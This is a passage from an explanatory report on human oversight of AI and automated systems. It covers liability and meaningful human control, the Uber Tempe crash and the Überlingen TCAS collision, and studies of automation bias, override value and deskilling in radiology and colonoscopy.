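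Companies can also answer for harm by paying damages, losing licences and explaining their decisions, none of which requires a person at the controls. Britain has partly moved towards this approach by protecting users of automated vehicles from prosecution for how the vehicles drive. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its defective products cause, even if it was not careless. This closes the gap in compensation without the need to find a person to blame.

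In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin, a lawyer, prefers negligence law, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Htin worries that strict liability would discourage innovation, especially by developers who release their software for others to modify, and that it suits unchanging products better than AI that changes after its release. These are reasons to limit when companies pay, not to put a person in charge of each decision.

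### Tracking and tracing

Many people want someone to have real control before any harm occurs, not just a company that pays afterwards. This is usually called meaningful human control. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by Article 36, a campaign group, and note that it still has no agreed definition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a precise account. They do not think it is enough for a person to be in the loop, because that person may just press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions:

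- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use is in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold that person to account for them.

Matthias discusses a medical system that can illustrate both conditions. It looks for cancer cells in microscope images of lung tissue and is meant for rural areas without an experienced pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms.

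Tracking first requires the software to respond to the facts. If a patient's cells were healthy and everything else stayed the same, the software should report that they were healthy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that failed a test of this kind. It seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. The lung software would fail in the same way if it had learned to recognise a dye that one hospital used mainly for its sickest patients.

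The software must also respond to people's reasons. If lung surgery is unusually dangerous at a particular clinic, false alarms do more harm there, so the clinic has good reason to want fewer of them. The software responds to that reason only if someone can change its threshold and its results change accordingly.

Tracing requires the same person to understand the system and accept responsibility for its effects. Suppose the developer knows that the software often raises false alarms but assumes the clinic's doctor will answer for them. The doctor accepts that responsibility but believes the software is almost always right. Each meets only half of the condition, so neither has meaningful control, and a needless operation could leave a responsibility gap. The clinic could prevent this gap by training the doctor in the software's limits.

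Neither condition requires a pathologist to approve each diagnosis. Liu and Xu are stricter. They would limit AI to a supporting role in high-risk work, with people making the final decision, and would let doctors change a diagnosis they dispute. The clinic could give its doctor that right, but it has no pathologist to confirm every result, which is why it needs the software.

Meeting both conditions also does not make the use of a system right. A clinic that deliberately raised the number of false alarms to sell more operations would be in full control of its software and fully to blame.

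### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car detected. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this sequence:

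| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternately | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

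Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

By the time the software recognised the danger, it could avoid Herzberg only by braking harder than Uber allowed. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second in such cases, because false alarms could make it brake violently for no reason. The car did not warn Vasquez when that second began. When it ended, the software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

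Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the others.

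Vasquez had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her last long glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted five. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data did not support this. Her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a second phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

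The NTSB determines causes, not legal fault. It concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

The NTSB also found serious failings at Uber, which had no dedicated safety manager for its test programme. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

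Uber banned its drivers from using phones at the wheel, but in the 11 months to February 2018 it caught 18 of them doing so. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. This casts some doubt on the idea that accountability makes human operators safe, although the threat of punishment might have worked better if Uber had checked more often.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019). In a March 2019 letter, the Arizona prosecutor Sheila Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, but did not explain why. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She was the only person convicted over the crash.

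### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applied the idea to blame. When a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may bear the moral and legal consequences despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen by accident or by design, according to a summary of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

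Moral crumple zones, in which a person takes the blame for a machine's failure, are a serious practical objection to the argument from responsibility. If the law requires someone to answer for a machine's failures, a company can comply by hiring a person to sit beside it. This gives the company someone to blame but does not necessarily make the machine safer. Doctors could be in a similar position when they have to decide whether to follow an AI's advice.

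The Tempe crash is a complicated example. In *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column on Elish's idea, John Naughton counts Vasquez and the pilots of the Air France flight among the operators the idea describes. Htin calls her a "liability sponge". Yet she had a clear view, a working brake and steering wheel, and a few seconds to use them, and she had broken a rule that she knew. She had more control than someone who confirms a computer's decision after it has taken effect.

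But Uber had far more control than Vasquez over the test programme's safety. After the crash it put a second person back in each car, began to monitor drivers' attention in real time, found a way to keep Volvo's braking switched on, and removed the one-second delay. Uber could have taken at least some of these steps before Herzberg died. The criminal case dealt only with Vasquez. It is reasonable to hold her responsible for watching her phone, and also to hold Uber responsible for relying so heavily on one person's attention.

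### Judging overseers by their actual capacity

Some lawyers want courts to look at whether an overseer could really have done the job. Htin builds on a formula that the American judge Learned Hand used to decide whether someone had been negligent. A person or company that fails to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a company could review recordings of its test drivers for $50,000 a year, which would reduce the yearly chance of a fatal crash by one percentage point. If the law counts a death as a loss of $10 million, then *P* × *L* is $100,000, and the company is negligent if it does not review them. (These figures are invented.)

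The formula gives an odd result for some human overseers. A hospital may buy software because it detects patterns in scans that doctors cannot see. No amount of effort would let a doctor check those patterns by eye, so *B* is in effect infinite. The doctor is not negligent, but the hospital's safeguard does not work either. Htin would therefore shift attention to the organisations that design the software and the job, and would give them three kinds of duty:

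- The organisation that uses the AI must design the overseer's job around human abilities. It might have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's, show them when the AI is unsure, and train them for its failures.
- The developer must show that it followed a recognised safety standard. If it cannot, and its system causes harm that nobody can explain, a court would presume that it was negligent.
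- Both must watch for failures after release and report them, and the developer must correct known faults.

The first duty would make it harder to use people as what Htin calls "warm bodies", who satisfy the law by being present but have no real influence. The second resembles a rule in the EU's new Product Liability Directive. If a product's technical complexity makes it too difficult for the victim to prove that the product caused the harm, a court can presume that it did. The company can then try to show otherwise.

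Htin's proposals still rely heavily on procedures, and good procedures do not guarantee a capable overseer. Uber had trained its drivers for at least three weeks, including practice with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and Vasquez had completed the Tempe route 73 times. To judge her actual capacity, a court would have needed evidence of how well drivers in her position noticed hazards late in a quiet shift. Companies could collect such evidence by testing overseers with staged failures during ordinary work.

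The argument from responsibility supports requiring that an identifiable person or company answer for each dangerous AI system and have enough power over it to make that fair. That power can consist of deciding where the system runs, how cautious it is and when to withdraw it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that a car unable to deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if planners give it a separate lane, even though nobody approves its turns.

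Some acts need approval one at a time because of the harm they could do, particularly irreversible acts that can kill. The need to hold someone responsible afterwards does not settle whether a person or an independent machine should check them. If a hospital chooses a person, it has to give that person enough time, information and power to refuse. Otherwise, the hospital itself should be responsible for the mistakes that the person lets through.

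## Whether people can monitor and check AI well enough

The arguments from unfamiliar conditions and from recognising incompetence both depend on people improving an AI system's results by checking its work. The argument from responsibility sometimes does too. A company can pay for harm without anyone checking the AI, but a hospital that makes a doctor approve each diagnosis presumably expects the doctor to prevent some of the wrong ones. Researchers have tested many times whether checking improves results, mostly with radiologists, and people have often checked less well than these arguments require.

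### Ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied people who run automated industrial plants. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", she observed that engineers automate a process partly because they think people are unreliable, yet leave people the tasks that the engineers cannot work out how to automate. The operator still has to watch the process for faults and take over when it goes wrong, and automation makes both tasks harder.

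Monitoring an automated system is hard because so little happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps for two hours and report each double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. Bainbridge concluded that even highly motivated people cannot watch closely for much longer than that if hardly anything changes. The Uber test driver in Tempe broke the rules by looking at a screen, but a driver who obeyed them would still have had to stay alert all evening while the car drove itself.

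Taking over is hard because operators who seldom control a plant by hand get out of practice. They also have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than ordinary running. Bainbridge noted that many operators of her day could still cope because they had once run their plants manually, but the next generation would not have this experience. The operators at Yokkaichi, for example, used to set the column's valves themselves, but anyone who joins the plant now may rarely do so. She therefore thought the most reliable automation might need the greatest investment in training.

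People are more likely to miss a fault when faults are rare, even if they examine every case. In 2005 the American psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. A person who reviews the output of an AI with a 1% error rate is in a similar position.

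An organisation can plant errors so that reviewers encounter them more often. Airport security software does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and then telling screeners whether they spotted them. A hospital could insert old scans with AI results it knows to be wrong, as long as nobody treats a patient based on one. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, four planted errors for every 100 real cases would make errors about five times as common. The hospital could also measure what share of the planted errors its reviewers catch, but it would need many of them for a precise estimate, because a reviewer who catches 30 out of 50 could have a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 75%. Several of the medical experiments below used planted errors to measure how people respond to bad advice, but none tested whether regular planting keeps reviewers alert.

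### When a right to override helps

A right to override can reduce harm or increase it, depending on how often the reviewer uses it correctly. Let *e* be the AI's error rate. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of the AI's errors, and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct outputs. *M* is the cost of an AI error that nobody corrects, and *W* is the cost of wrongly overriding a correct output. Compared with accepting everything the AI produces, the right to override helps if

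*e* × *d* × *M* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *W*

The left side is the harm that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the harm that the reviewer causes. Suppose both kinds of mistake cost the same, and the reviewer corrects 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs. For 1,000 cases:

| AI's error rate | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 19 | 11 fewer mistakes |
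| 1% | 6 | about 20 | about 14 more mistakes |
| 0.1% | fewer than 1 | about 20 | about 19 more mistakes |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows. As the AI improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and slightly more chances to make a correct output wrong. With these figures, the reviewer stops being useful once the AI's error rate falls below about 3.2%.

Both *d* and *f* probably change as the AI improves. Developers tend to fix the obvious errors first, so the remaining errors are subtler and rarer, which makes them easier to miss and lowers *d*. But a reviewer who comes to trust the AI may also override it less often, which lowers *f*. If *f* fell from 2% to 0.5%, the reviewer of an AI with a 1% error rate would be slightly useful again, correcting 6 wrong outputs and spoiling only 5 correct ones.

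The answer can change if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If an uncorrected error does ten times as much harm as a mistaken override, reviewing the AI that errs 1% of the time prevents 60 units of harm and causes about 20. At that error rate, overriding is worthwhile if an uncorrected error is at least 3.3 times as harmful. At an error rate of 0.1%, it has to be about 33 times as harmful. A ratio that high is plausible if a mistaken override only means a second doctor looks at a scan, but less plausible if it means withholding a drug the patient needs. The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time, which could have gone to other patients.

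A hospital can estimate part of this from its own records. The Italian radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, advises his colleagues to write one line whenever they overrule the AI or it overrules them, because a year of such notes would show where the software fails on their own patients. If the hospital later finds out who was right, it can count the good and bad overrides. But the overrides don't include errors that the reviewer accepted, so the hospital cannot estimate *d* from these records. To do that, it needs to plant errors or check a random sample of accepted cases. Pesapane bases his advice on experience, not on a trial showing that such audits improve care.

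### Radiologists who see a wrong answer

Automation bias can greatly lower *d*. It can lead people to act on a wrong suggestion (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* warns psychologists about both errors in their own work.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured the effect of wrong suggestions on 27 radiologists. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with a suggested rating from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The last column below applies the average percentages to those 40 mammograms:

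| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 24.7 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 25.7 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28.5 |

Someone who accepted every suggestion would have got 28 right. Overriding suggestions therefore worsened the less experienced radiologists' results and very slightly improved those of the most experienced. The radiologists never rated these mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment does not show how well they would have done alone.

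The experiment used simulated AI suggestions, so advances in AI have not made it outdated. But its figures would not apply to an ordinary clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites the simulated product and the high error rate as reasons for caution. A radiologist would probably soon notice if their software was wrong 30% of the time.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They examined 60 mammograms without AI, then examined them again with commercial AI software at least six weeks later. The software missed 14 cancers in the set. The readers found a median of 71% of these cancers on their own, but only 39% with the software. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second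 on these scans when using the software.

Readers judged healthy mammograms more accurately with AI software even when it wrongly marked them as suspicious. On 14 such scans, they correctly cleared 39% with the software and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these scans, on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI but only two did with it. The software had scored its marks at only 10 and 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers. The researchers chose the scans so that the software was wrong on nearly half of them, and the readers always read the scans without AI first, so the figures do not show whether the software would help or harm an ordinary screening programme.

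Experience seems to protect people more from an AI's false marks than from its omissions, because an expert can inspect a false mark and dismiss it but has no mark to check when the AI misses something. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had wrongly marked harmless features as aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63% of the time without AI, but only 23% of the time with it. The most experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both conditions. The British readers were also very experienced, but they missed many of the cancers that their software had missed.

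According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch thinks people are less prone to automation bias if they feel accountable for their own decisions. His experiment did not test this. If he is right, accountability could make overseers better at their job and also give victims someone to hold responsible.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A common proposal is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Pesapane puts this first among the habits he would teach trainees, but an experiment he led gives it little support. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three rounds: without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced the software. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category.

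When radiologists saw the AI's rating before making their own judgement, they followed the altered rating in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they judged first, they gave up a correct judgement for the altered rating in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). These percentages measure slightly different mistakes, and six radiologists are a small sample. Even so, radiologists who had already reached the right answer did not reliably keep it.

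Both figures fell by about half with the heatmaps, to 17.8% and 17.2%, but the radiologists always used the heatmaps last, when they had had the most practice with the scans and the AI. *From model failure to system harm* cites a larger, randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a deliberately biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and visual explanations did not significantly protect them.

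Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders in a different task. They asked 70 American doctors to diagnose written cases and propose next steps. All used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's and comment on disagreements. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 first answered with ordinary resources such as medical websites, then showed their answers to the AI and could revise them.

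| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors who judged first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

AI clearly helped the doctors. The 3-point difference between those who saw the AI's answer first and those who judged first could easily be due to chance, but the doctors who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to patients. When the doctors who judged first then consulted the AI, their score for those decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

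Seeing the doctor's diagnoses first also influenced the AI. In a sample of the AI's answers, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had already seen them, but in only 3% when it went first. The researchers had told the AI to ignore the doctor's answers, but this evidently did not work. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore have the software finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

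The trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025, so its AI score is out of date, but its findings on how the order affected people and software may hold for longer. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), a broader review of 52 clinical studies by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, also supports showing the AI's answer early. It found greater benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first.

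Judging first, before seeing the AI's answer, is the most thoroughly tested remedy here, but it has not proved reliable. It may still be worth doing to gather evidence. A hospital that records the doctor's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision can see when the AI led the doctor to correct a mistake and when it led the doctor to abandon a good judgement.

### Too little weight on the AI's answer

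People can also give an AI's output too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists, because many of the illnesses being assessed have no definitive test.

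The AI dated from 2019 but was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Seeing its predictions moved their assessments towards the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history did improve accuracy, so the radiologists could use information that the AI lacked.

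Agarwal and colleagues trace the poor result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own impressions, although both came partly from the same image. Suppose half of a group of patients have an illness. A radiologist sees a shadow on one patient's X-ray and puts the odds of illness at 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI also gives 75%. If the two opinions rested on separate evidence, the combined odds would be 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90%. But if both rest entirely on the same shadow, the right answer is still 75%, and a radiologist who counts the shadow twice will be overconfident.

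An ideal combination of the radiologists' information and the AI's would have performed slightly better than either alone. Its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Because the radiologists could not combine the two well, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI without a radiologist. People would still keep some authority under this arrangement. In the Swedish screening trial, for example, they decided which scores would send a scan to a second radiologist. But nobody would check many of the individual diagnoses, and the researchers did not test the arrangement in a working hospital.

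Radiologists gave the AI too little weight in this experiment and too much in the experiments that included wrong suggestions. Both findings can be true, because people can ignore good advice in one case and follow bad advice in the next. Reviewers need to be able to tell good advice from bad, and telling them to trust the AI more or to trust it less would not give them that ability.

### When people and AI do better together

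*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest analysis of the question, combined 106 experiments covering many kinds of work, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are a fair test of the right to override.

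They report differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The average conceals two opposite results:

- If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46).
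- If the AI was better than the people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, people who could see an AI's answers and reject them did better than the AI alone in one task and worse in another. Both tasks used the same design, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time in each. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, barely better than guessing, and 69% with the AI, 4 points below the AI alone.

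Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, overseers are most useful where they still outperform the AI, and become less useful as it overtakes them. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average, although designers often rely on them to help overseers.

The experiments predate today's models, and newer medical reviews are less decisive. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel and co-authors) combined 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that physicians using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, showed a small improvement over physicians alone (*g* = 0.20). That result does not show how they compare with the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten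 studies that met its criteria. In those that included AI working alone, adding a clinician did not always improve the results.

Some doctors and investors now argue that hospitals should prepare to stop having people check AI's work. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on an August essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, in which Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors say they expect AI to be ready to do some clinical work without a doctor by 2030. They argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians, physicians who try to correct it will probably make care worse. They compare medicine with chess, where strong players could still improve a computer's game for some years after computers began beating champions, but could no longer do so by 2017.

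Their prediction follows from the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, but it depends on AI being better than physicians in real clinics. The authors acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. In one comparison they cite, an AI system made the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which most physicians have at work. One author runs a company that uses AI in healthcare, and another has invested in it and in OpenAI. Chess also has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, whereas a patient may have an illness nobody has thought to test for.

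The pattern counts more against having people review every output than against human authority in general. If the AI is better overall but worse on certain patients, a hospital could send only those patients to doctors. Selective prediction can also limit the damage by withholding the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which researchers divided the parts of a task between people and AI in advance. The average result was positive, but three experiments were too few to rule out chance.

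### Losing the skill to take over

Medicine now has some evidence for Bainbridge's worry about lost practice. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. In 2025 the Polish researcher Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared how well doctors did without this help before and after their clinics introduced it. The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies* reports that the study covered 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four centres.

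The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. In an analysis that also considered patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower after the doctors began using AI.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, and suggested that the extra work could have made the doctors less thorough (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The study is still a reason to look for loss of skill elsewhere.

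Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose an experiment that could separate the causes. Some people would always have the AI, some would never have it, some would start using it partway through, and others would lose it partway through. Chance would decide who went into which group. The effect on skill is then

(results of people who have just lost the AI) − (results of people who never had it)

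A negative answer would mean that using the AI had made people worse at working without it. Because both groups would be working at the same time, a general rise in workload would not produce a false result. The design can also show whether people become more trusting, more careful or more tired of alerts as they use a system. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 took the effects of repeated use into account. Trials that ignore these effects may be a poor guide to how a reviewer will handle the thousandth case.

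Bainbridge suggested that operators should control their plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Doctors could similarly do some colonoscopies without AI. The Polish study did not compare different amounts of practice, so it cannot show how much would be enough. If AI helps doctors to find more adenomas, a patient whose doctor switches it off for practice may be worse off. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid this problem, but it would not give doctors practice in moving the camera.

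### Forty-one oversight policies

Governments often require human oversight without evidence that it will work. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms in government. Some banned or restricted decisions made entirely by a computer, some required that officials be free to reject its advice, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms appear safe and letting vendors and agencies avoid responsibility. The official who approves the computer's decision may then become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

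Green wanted agencies to prove that human oversight works rather than assume it. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that people could oversee it effectively. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it.

His conclusion is probably too broad to apply to all safety-critical work. The policies concerned government decisions, and a welfare official's work differs from a radiologist's. The bird experiment also shows that people can improve on an AI's answers when they are better at the task than it is. But the duty to provide evidence would work equally well for a hospital or power station. A hospital could use trial runs to estimate *d* and *f* for its own staff, then put them into the override formula with its own estimate of the harms.

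The usual response to evidence of poor oversight is to call for better staffing. Gaube and colleagues include available time, suitable skills and clear responsibilities among the conditions for effective oversight. None of the experiments described here varied time or staff numbers alone, so they cannot show how much either would help. Time alone is not enough. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, freelancers who spent about 20 minutes researching each of a language model's answers were no more accurate than if they had accepted them all. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Extra time is therefore most useful to a reviewer who can check the AI's output against independent evidence, such as an earlier scan or a blood test.

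People can also oversee an AI by studying its results over days or weeks, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, instead of reviewing each output. Like random checks of the cases an AI handles on its own, this can reveal a rise in the error rate that nobody would notice from single scans. The auditor doesn't need to read scans better than the AI or stay alert through an uneventful shift. But an audit doesn't help against a single rare error that could destroy a plant.

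## When a machine may overrule a person

Engineers often guard against rare but destructive errors with machines that act without anyone's approval. Such machines brake cars, pull fighter aircraft out of dives and shut down nuclear reactors. They are the hardest cases for asymmetric authority, because safety engineers decided that the person in a dangerous situation should not make the final decision.

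Most of these machines follow fixed rules rather than learning from data, so few people would call them AI today. But they raise the same question of who should prevail when a person and a machine disagree, and several have long accident records.

### The Überlingen collision

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with the same equipment on other aircraft. TCAS first alerts the crew to another aircraft with a traffic advisory. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the crew to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate so that they instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

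BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs the last minute before the collision. Both crews received a traffic advisory 50 seconds before impact. Seven seconds later the controller told the Tupolev to descend. Just as its crew began to do so, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions, repeated his own. The Boeing's captain followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

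The controller was badly placed to decide. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years, leaving him to work at two stations and deal with a delayed Airbus. He did not know that maintenance had disabled the visual collision warning on his radar. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by telephone.

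BFU attributed the accident to the controller's late instruction and the crew's decision to continue descending, but also to incomplete and partly contradictory rules about TCAS. In a letter that August, ICAO (2002), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, pointed out that its training objectives already called for pilots to follow TCAS if a controller contradicted it. Controllers also had to stop trying to change an aircraft's path once its pilot reported a resolution advisory. But this second rule works only if the controller hears the report. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, and the controller missed the message.

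ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes a similar conflict before Überlingen, a near-collision over Japan in January 2001 in which a crew manoeuvred against TCAS after a controller gave a conflicting instruction. ICAO then strengthened its rules. Under its *Operation of ACAS Equipment* (2003), pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

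In the last minute before a possible collision, pilots have two good reasons to follow TCAS rather than the controller. TCAS has more current information because a controller's radar updates more slowly, as FlightGlobal explains. It also coordinates the two crews, which cannot easily agree on a plan themselves. If one crew follows TCAS and the other improvises, the first crew's correct manoeuvre can cause a collision. Pilots may therefore be safer if they all follow TCAS, even if it does not always choose the better direction.

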